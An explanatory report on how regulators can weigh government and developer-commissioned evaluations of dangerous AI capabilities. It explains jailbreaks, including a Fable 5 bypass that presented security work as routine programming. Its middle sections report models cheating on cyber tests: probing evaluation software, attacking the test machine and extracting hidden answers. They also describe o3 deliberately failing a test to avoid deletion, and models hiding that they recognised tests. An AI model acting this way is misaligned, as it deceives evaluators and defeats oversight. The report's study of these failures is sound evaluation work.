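# How regulators should weigh government and developer-commissioned evaluations of dangerous AI capabilities

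## Who tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and who acts on the results?

Developers, outside organisations and government bodies all test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. These are abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, helping to make a biological weapon or automating AI research. The results inform decisions about whether a company releases a model, who may use it and what protections it has. In the United Kingdom and the United States, nearly all government testing before release depends on voluntary agreements, and the public bodies that run the tests generally have no power to restrict a model themselves.

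### What the tests measure

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave or how well its protections hold. Researchers usually put a series of questions or scenarios to a model and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes. More elaborate methods in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* include simulated computer networks for a model to attack, and studies that compare people with and without AI help. The institute (UK AISI), a government body, found that non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet.

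A model's score depends partly on elicitation, which is the effort, tools and computing that an evaluator uses to draw out the most the model can do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from UK AISI's simulated network attacks. When the institute raised the token budget from 10 million to 100 million (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59%, and it was still improving at the largest budget. Such a score is therefore only a lower bound on what the model can do.

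Developers add safeguards to their models to stop users from reaching dangerous capabilities. A developer may train the model to refuse certain requests, or add a classifier, a separate program that screens requests and blocks the harmful ones. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful tasks, so an attacker who has one does not need to find a new jailbreak for each request.

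Evaluators therefore run two kinds of test. To measure capability, they try to remove the effect of safeguards, often by using a "helpful-only" version of the model, which answers any request, harmful or not. The result indicates what the model could do for someone who had defeated its safeguards. To test the safeguards themselves, evaluators leave them on and measure how much effort it takes to break them. UK AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, but the effort required varies enormously. Of two models released six months apart, one took its experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other for certain kinds of malicious request. In OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied.

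Mixing up the two tests leads to bad conclusions. A model that refuses a question in a capability test gets a low mark even if it knows the answer, so OpenAI recommends that evaluators report how many of their samples were spoiled by refusals. A very capable model with strong safeguards may also pose less danger to the public than a weaker one with none. Anyone reading that a model "did not help" with an attack first has to find out whether it refused or lacked the ability.

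Developers and regulators link test results to decisions through capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have said extra protection or restriction is due. OpenAI sets such thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In June 2026 the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and concluded that it fell short of the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement (METR, 2026). METR based this conclusion partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress, because it did not consider its own measurement robust.

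Anthropic and a government evaluator, UK AISI, agreed about the danger of Anthropic's model Mythos, and Anthropic made the decision about its release. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) recounts how the company decided against a general release because the model could identify and exploit software vulnerabilities. Some observers dismissed the decision as publicity. UK AISI then determined that Mythos could manage a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, a job that would take humans 20 hours. Anthropic gave access to a select group of private organisations and, after negotiations with the White House, to the federal government, so that they could take precautions.

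### Who the evaluators are

The developer's own staff are the first to evaluate any model. The company chooses them, pays them and decides what they publish, and nobody else gets comparable access. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, its staff retrained the model to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure for such work, so the company asked outsiders to review its methods and results rather than repeat the experiments. Developers usually publish their findings in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) objects that readers can rarely tell from such public information whether a company softened or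 withheld bad results.

Developers also commission outside firms and research groups to evaluate their models. The developer selects the assessor, negotiates the terms and usually offers to pay. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or in credit towards using its models, and states that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline the money. Assessors may receive early versions of a model, versions with fewer safeguards and, in several cases, the model's chain of thought, the running text in which it reasons before answering. In return they sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI describes its review of their publications as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the contract excerpts it has released are broader and require written approval before "any publication or disclosure". Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees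 the terms of such contracts, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

A newer arrangement places the evaluator inside the AI company. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators it plans to give access similar to that of Anthropic employees. NPR reported that this was the field's first embedded evaluation partnership.

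METR belongs to a smaller group of evaluators that developers invite but do not pay. Donors fund it, and according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no compensation for its model evaluations and risk assessments, although companies give it access and free tokens. For the test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire about risk. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR had an informal understanding that these staff would check only for confidential material, and it changed none of its conclusions after their review. But METR cautioned that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk based on non-public information, and that nobody should treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

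METR can avoid such terms by testing a model after release, without the developer's involvement. It did this in three of the 15 model evaluations on its list, which covered the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. The other 12 were partnerships with developers.

The state pays government evaluators, and developers do not choose them from among competitors. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government promised publicly accountable evaluations and argued that only governments can run tests related to national security, because these tests require access to very sensitive knowledge. UK AISI had studied more than 30 advanced systems by late 2025 and publishes some of its results. techUK (2024), the British technology industry's trade association, reported that the institute would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and would restrict proprietary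 or security-sensitive findings.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests, and CAISI's agreements with developers allow work in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It later stopped publishing its research, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November.

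UK AISI and CAISI cannot demand access to unreleased models. They can test a model before release only if its developer agrees, which gives companies some leverage over government evaluators too, though less than they have over contractors. Evaluators don't need the developer's agreement to test a model that anyone can download. CAISI, for example, assessed GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai had released it openly.

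The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the European Union's AI Act, so it is much closer to enforcement than the British and American bodies are. It relies on outsiders, including METR, for some of its technical expertise. In November 2026, the state of New York added its own programme at Binghamton University, but Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that the programme's researchers can study only what AI companies disclose publicly.

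### Government testing since 2023

The government bodies that test AI models are new, and most have already changed their names. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in 2023, the year it hosted the first AI Safety Summit, and the institute began evaluating models that November. The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute at about the same time and placed it within NIST. The two institutes signed a memorandum of understanding and, according to the British institute, began to prepare joint testing. In August 2024, the American institute announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. An international network of such bodies followed in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

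The first renaming came on 14 February 2025, when the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In the UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said the institute's work would not change, but the announcement narrowed its focus to serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech.

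The American institute became CAISI in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made it industry's main point of contact within the US government for testing and joint research. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. The international network has also renamed itself, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, 2026), so none of the three bodies now has "safety" in its name.

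On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that the centre had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Five large American developers were then taking part in its testing. The centre changed its name again that autumn. NIST's web page for it, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses the new name but still lists a summer assessment under CAISI, the name most people know.

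### Who acts on a finding

A regulator acts on findings, for example by restricting a release, and may or may not also do the testing. In Britain the two roles are separate. techUK stressed that UK AISI is not a regulator and that it intended its evaluations to give early warning of potential harm, not to certify models as "safe" or "unsafe". Ministers have kept the system voluntary. When UK AISI documented AI agents taking unauthorised actions during its cyber tests in July 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary approach but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

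In the United States, more than one agency may have to handle a finding. Ball and Frazier doubt that the president has the legal authority to make developers submit models for vetting, and they propose a voluntary process. A developer would give CAISI its model two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found that the model exposed critical infrastructure to attack, it would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend public and private networks. The agency could draw on a federal fund to help potential victims prepare only after CISA's director judged that a significant incident was likely to occur imminently. No one would forbid the release at any stage. The executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 also relies on voluntary access and expressly creates no licensing requirement, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes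 Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

Because different people test a model and act on the results, the official who decides may never have used the model. That official relies on reports from testers who had different versions of it, different amounts of time and different limits on what they could say.

Some organisations contribute to both government and industry reports. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It is also a partner of UK AISI, which appears among METR's funders. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk that humans lose control of AI systems. Government testing also draws on private work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem, a set of tests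 for chemistry risks developed through a partnership with the American centre.

Government evaluators also help the companies whose models they test. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute with work that led to concrete improvements in OpenAI's systems, and the UK institute lists its ability to support companies' safety decisions among its strengths. This work is useful, but it means that the labels "government" and "developer-commissioned" only roughly indicate how independent a finding is.

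With Mythos, evidence from the company and the government evaluator supported the same conclusion. But a government evaluator could report that a model can carry out a serious cyberattack, while an outside evaluator chosen by the developer reports that it cannot. What should the regulator do if both evaluators have competent staff and each saw something the other did not?

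## Why do competent evaluators reach different findings about the same model?

Competent evaluators often disagree about a model because they tested different versions of it, gave it different tools or set it different tasks. Their results also differ by chance, or because the model cheated or detected that it was being tested. Even evaluators who agree on every measurement can disagree about what counts as dangerous. A regulator who finds the cause of a disagreement can often settle it without deciding which evaluator to trust.

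The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and three evaluators soon described it in very different terms. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the model, lists coding scores close to those of the best American models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, K3 scored 88.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8%. A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed K3 significantly below the leading models at cyberattacks. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the private security firm Irregular, concluded that the distance to the frontier on some long cyber tasks "may be shrinking". All three can be right, because Moonshot listed no benchmark devoted to cyberattacks, the two institutes tested only cyberattack capabilities, and Irregular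 was describing a trend since late 2025.

The institutes relied on two tests. In ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University developed, a model receives 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and tries to turn each one into a working attack. The leading models achieved the most severe result, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker hijack the target, on an average of 20 flaws. K3 achieved it on none. The other test was "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that UK AISI had also used on Mythos. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts within 100 million tokens, while the best closed models (those whose developers keep the underlying files private) did so in 6 and 7 of 10. The institutes called these results preliminary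 because K3's hosting arrangements limited them to a few tests.

### Different versions and different safeguards

Developers often change a model and keep its name. The UK AI Security Institute tested two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a cyberattack test. The first completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, and the second in 6 of 10, according to the institute. Some people had judged Mythos Preview no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The research group Epoch AI thinks the version change helps explain the public argument over this, and its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* points out that the early version was much weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received.

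DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, changed far more between its spring preview and its August build. Its score on CyberGym, a benchmark of offensive cyber skills, rose from 52.7% to 83.3%, according to FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*. Vals AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* (2026) put the August build at 96.4% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software. CAISI had measured 74% for the preview. The two evaluators tested different versions, but a reader who compared their figures by model name alone would see a 22-point disagreement.

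Safeguards can distort a comparison in the same way. To measure capabilities, CAISI used versions of the American models without system-level safeguards such as classifiers. But when Moonshot tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of long coding jobs, the model's safeguards triggered "fallbacks" on 35% of the tasks, diverting the work to a substitute. Moonshot warned that this may have lowered Fable 5's score, which was 35% against K3's 42%. K3's lead on that benchmark may therefore reflect Anthropic's safeguards more than either model's ability.

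### Different elicitation

Small choices by the evaluator can change a score by several points. For mathematics problems, CAISI gave Z.ai's model GLM-5.2 a prompt that the developer uses, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt.

The harness, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps, affects some models' scores but hardly changes others'. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8*, lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 85% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with one harness and 78.9% with another. Kimi K3 scored 67.5% and 67.3% on the coding benchmark DeepSWE with two harnesses. An evaluator has to measure the effect, because nobody can predict it from the harness alone.

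Evaluators also disagree about what makes a comparison fair. In many of its coding tests, Moonshot ran K3 with Moonshot's own agent software and each American model with its developer's. For its DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI gave every model the same agent software and token budget. CAISI's method suits a ranking, since no model gets special treatment. But an attacker will use whatever tools work best, so the higher of two honest scores is usually the better guide to how dangerous a model is.

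The institutes acknowledge that their tests may not show everything a model can do. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI said it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, which anyone can download, run and modify, because it had not tuned its setup to them. It gave each model five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When it raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used a larger set of tasks, each open model still matched the same closed models as before. Rankings may therefore stay the same even when a different token budget would change the scores.

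### Different tasks and grading

CAISI's results mostly agreed with those of Chinese developers when both ran the same benchmark. The table compares CAISI's results with those in Z.ai's model card and in DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

| Model | Benchmark | Developer's result | CAISI's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.2% | 91.4% |
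| GLM-5.2 | AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 99.2% | Reproduced the developer's result |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (preview) | GPQA Diamond | 90.1% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (preview) | SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 80.6% | 74% |

CAISI repeated the science and mathematics benchmarks to check that it was running the models correctly, and the agreement in scores makes an error unlikely. The exception is software repair, where CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It suspects that its system prompt, harness and token budget are the reason. CAISI capped each task at 500,000 "weighted" tokens, with text the model reads counting for less than text it writes. DeepSeek allowed up to 500 steps and a context of 512,000 tokens, which is the amount of text the model could take into account at once.

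That explanation is only partly satisfying. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79% in the same CAISI setup, less than two points below the 80.8% in DeepSeek's report, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored almost seven points below its reported result. A tight budget would have this effect if V4 Pro needs more tokens per task than Opus 4.6, but the published scores alone are not enough to tell whether it does.

The larger disagreement comes from benchmarks that only one side ran. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI concluded that it was about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. Compared with Opus 4.6, V4 Pro did much worse on three benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported:

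- PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language: 44% against 60%.
- The semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning: 46% against 63%.
- CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges: 32% against 46%. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from a subset of the tasks.

Developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen, so private tests give some protection against inflated scores. But neither the developer nor anyone else can check those tests. V4 Pro's weak results on private tests could mean that its training data contained answers to public ones, but they could equally mean that it is worse at the particular skills the private tests measure.

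The eight-month figure also depends on how CAISI combines its benchmarks. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which model *i* solves task *j* with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty and σ is the logistic function. CAISI fits the abilities and difficulties to all the results together, then compares each model with the trend among leading American models. On its scale, 200 points correspond to three times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so on a task that Opus 4.6 solves half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about a quarter of the time.

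CAISI gave equal weight to five fields: cyber, software, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks, so an evaluator who gave mathematics more weight would have found a shorter lag. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, which guards against picking favourable ones. But the chart it used to contrast its findings with DeepSeek's shows only benchmarks on which V4 Pro lagged. DeepSeek acknowledged in its report that open models still trailed closed ones on coding tasks.

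Z.ai said that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found that it scored only 41.7% on PortBench, far below the 60% scored by the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai published no cyber results to compare with CAISI's. The two government bodies, CAISI and UK AISI, broadly agreed on the model's cyber skills. CAISI found them level with those of Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and UK AISI found the same on short tasks. On long simulated attacks, UK AISI found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

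Cyber skill is too broad to measure with one score. In the table that FriendliAI reproduces, Kimi K3 scored 80% on CyberGym, close to Fable 5's 83.1%. But on ExploitBench, K3 never achieved the code execution that the best models managed on about half the flaws. Someone who saw only the CyberGym result would place K3 near the frontier.

Evaluators also grade differently. CAISI's ExploitBench score includes credit for partial progress towards a working attack, while Irregular counts only verified solutions. K3 had none on Irregular's hardest tests, which use real targets, despite what the firm called "meaningful progress". One evaluator could report such a result as a low score and another as zero.

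### Too few runs

A model that succeeds at an attack one time in ten has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of failing ten times in a row. An evaluator who stopped after ten attempts would then report no successes, and a reader might conclude that the model cannot carry out the attack.

Suppose that a model succeeds at an attack in 10% of attempts, and two evaluators each give it ten attempts with identical tools. Each evaluator has about a 65% chance of seeing at least one success. The chance that one sees a success and the other sees none is therefore 2 × 0.35 × 0.65, or about 45%. In that case they would disagree about whether the model "can" do it, although neither made a mistake. An evaluator would need 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

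Kimi K3 succeeded on The Last Ones in only 1 of 10 attempts, which leaves its true success rate very uncertain. The exact 95% confidence interval is 0.3% to 45%, which overlaps the interval of 26% to 88% for the model that succeeded in 6 of 10. By Fisher's exact test, two equally capable models would produce a split at least this uneven with a two-sided probability of about 0.06, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold for significance. For the comparison with the model that succeeded in 7 of 10, the probability is about 0.02.

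The completed attacks alone are therefore modest evidence that K3 is weaker. ExploitBench is much stronger evidence, because a difference of 0 against 20 out of 41 would almost never arise by chance. The average number of steps also provides evidence, because it includes all ten attempts, even those that stopped short.

Repeating a task many times does not make up for a lack of different tasks. Repeating one simulated attack shows how reliably a model can carry out that attack, but gives much less evidence of how it would do on another network. UK AISI treats results from its few simulated networks as weaker evidence than results from its 70 short tasks, though only eight of those 70 are at the expert level.

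Margins of error can also leave out sources of variation. On 8 July CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Two weeks later, its joint assessment with UK AISI reported a score of 24% for the same model, almost three standard errors higher. The published standard error probably covers chance variation between runs but not changes in how the evaluators set up the test.

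### Models that cheat or notice the test

In July 2026, UK AISI reported that all five models it had checked for cheating tried to cheat in its cyber tests. In these tests, a model has to hack a simulated system, within fixed rules, to find a hidden string of characters. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as a shortcut that falls outside the task or breaks its rules, whether or not the model means to deceive. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked the machine running the test and probed the evaluation software for answers. A configuration error made one task impossible, and the model working on it set off a security alert when it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's systems.

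The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates, with 475 runs for each model:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These are minimum figures, because UK AISI used another AI model to read the transcripts and it may have missed some cases. The tested models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, described it as wrong less than half the time, and often did not mention it in their chain of thought, so UK AISI's staff also read transcripts by hand before the institute publishes a capability score. As far as it knows, no successful cheating has inflated its published results. An evaluator without time to check transcripts this way could honestly report a higher score for the same model.

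Catching the cheating does not settle how to count it, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "time horizon": roughly, the length of software task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. Sol's cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

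| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Each method has a flaw. A model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting every cheating attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting these attempts as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them left METR without data on several of its longest tasks, of which it had few. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. METR considered none of the three numbers robust. Two evaluators could have run these tests, recorded the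 same behaviour and, by scoring the cheating differently, published results that differed by a factor of more than 20.

METR and UK AISI also appear to disagree about which model cheats most. Sol had the highest rate recorded in METR's tests, but in UK AISI's tests GPT-5.4 cheated more often than Sol (14.1% versus 12.6%, over 475 runs each). That difference could easily be due to chance. The two organisations also used different tasks, and METR believes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

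A model that notices it is being tested may deliberately lower its score. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test. A hidden note stated that the developers would delete models with high scores. The model worked out all the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a failing set. Evaluators may not notice when a model recognises a test. UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Recognising a test does not prove that a model underperformed on it, but the same model could behave differently on two evaluators' tests if one looks more artificial than the other.

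### Different baselines and thresholds

Some evaluators measure what a model can do, while others measure how much it adds to what people can already do. The amount it adds depends on who those people are and what other resources they have. UK AISI found that AI helped novices write virus-recovery protocols, measured against a baseline of internet use. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the American think tank CSIS, discusses that result alongside a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, which found that AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage procedure.

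The findings are compatible because writing a protocol is different from carrying it out. Laboratory work also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, which a chatbot cannot supply. A trial of 153 people can also miss a modest benefit, so finding no significant effect does not show that there was none. Neither result is much evidence about trained biologists with a laboratory, whom a model might help in other ways.

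The assessment of Kimi K3 contains two conclusions that would sound contradictory if they came from different evaluators. The model was well behind the frontier, but it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had directed it to do so and given it initial access. The first conclusion matters more for comparing American and Chinese technology, but K3's rank is irrelevant to a company with poor defences. The simulated network in the assessment was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route that its designers had deliberately left open.

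Evaluators and developers may also agree on the measurements but set different thresholds for "dangerous". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats Sol as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but not in AI self-improvement. METR's conclusion that Sol fell short of the "Critical" threshold covered only self-improvement. These findings are compatible, but a headline saying that OpenAI had called the model highly capable and METR had cleared it would make them seem to conflict.

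Developers can also make different release decisions about models with the same level of ability. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts and the early version of Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10. That difference is negligible with so few runs. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, while Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected organisations. A regulator could not have determined which company was right by running the same test more times, because the answer also depends on safeguards and on how much risk is acceptable.

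### A checklist for apparent conflicts

Before treating two findings as a conflict, a regulator can put these questions to both evaluators:

1. Which build of the model did you test, and on what date? A shared name is not enough.
2. Which safeguards were active, and how many tasks did refusals or fallbacks affect?
3. What prompt, harness, token budget and number of attempts did you use? If the lower score came from the weaker setup, it is a lower bound and does not contradict the higher one.
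4. Which tasks did you set, and did partial progress count? Scores on different benchmarks can differ without conflicting.
5. How many runs and how many separate tasks support the result? With ten runs each, "it succeeded once" and "it never succeeded" are compatible.
6. How did you look for cheating and deliberate underperformance, and how did you score them?
7. Did you measure the model's ability or its added benefit? If the latter, for whom, and compared with what?
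8. What level of ability did you count as dangerous, and in which field?

If the answers differ, the regulator can often ask one evaluator to repeat the test under the other's conditions. This is easy with an open-weight model, but a closed model requires the developer's cooperation. If the answers match and the gap is too large to be due to chance, the findings do conflict, and the regulator has to decide how much weight to give each.

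## What happened when the US government and Anthropic disagreed about Claude Fable 5?

On 12 June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their launch. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The government treated this as a threat to national security, while Anthropic called it a minor flaw that gave attackers only what they could get from weaker models. Both sides accepted that the bypass worked. Anthropic's tests showed that weaker models could match the results Amazon obtained, but the tests did not measure the most an attacker could have got from Fable 5 by using the bypass.

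### From launch to withdrawal

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company launched both on 9 June. It released Fable 5 to the public with the strongest safeguards it had ever applied. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic deliberately set a wide "safety margin" for Fable 5's classifiers, so they blocked requests that didn't look very clearly safe, including many harmless ones.

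A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government before release and received its approval, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that officials had also made clear that the release would be the first test case for the president's new executive order on AI.

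Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards by presenting security work as routine programming, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about another subject, and they encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Fortune (2026) reported that he did so the same day.

The government contacted Anthropic on Friday 12 June, and accounts of the calls conflict. David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or take the model down, and that Amodei refused (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). White House officials called the export controls a last resort after hours of asking for cooperation,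 according to Fortune (2026). But a source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the government gave no details in the first call and only asked the company to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

These accounts are partly compatible. Anthropic may have declined to shut down the model at short notice while remaining willing to repair it, and officials may have understood that as a refusal. All the accounts come from people with a stake in the dispute, several of them anonymous.

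At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, barring all foreign nationals from both models unless the company obtained a licence. The ban applied inside the United States too, even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost every day. On 26 June the government allowed the company to restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained in close cooperation with the government. S&P Global (2026) describes the restriction as "partially reversed", perhaps because Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5.

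### Did the bypass work?

Anthropic reviewed Amazon's report and trained a classifier to block the technique, but the company and the government still disagreed about how much the bypass had exposed. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and exposed no abilities unique to Mythos.

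Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security and a former government adviser, examined Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and supported the company. According to *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026), she found the technique simple and considered the resulting work vital to people who defend software. She said it did not unlock Mythos's most dangerous ability, which is to find several flaws and chain them into an attack without human help. Moussouris told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026), but Anthropic chose her, which makes her an invited evaluator. Her public account of what the researchers did is still better evidence than the officials' broader claim, for which Fox Business reported no technical support.

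Amazon stood to both lose and gain from a report that damaged Anthropic. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to add as much as $20 billion, according to GeekWire, and it supplies much of Anthropic's cloud computing. But it also develops AI models that compete with Anthropic's. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) asks why a major investor would do such damage, and Kahn notes that Amazon's reasons for testing the safeguards remain unclear. Anthropic confirmed the bypass, so Amazon's motives matter little to whether it worked, but they could have affected how serious Jassy made it sound when he spoke privately to Bessent.

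Jassy may not have been the only executive to raise concerns. A Reuters report, carried by Arab News as *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, describes him as "among" the technology leaders who did so that week. If other companies had found the same bypass independently, that would confirm that it was easy to find, but it would be little evidence of how dangerous it was.

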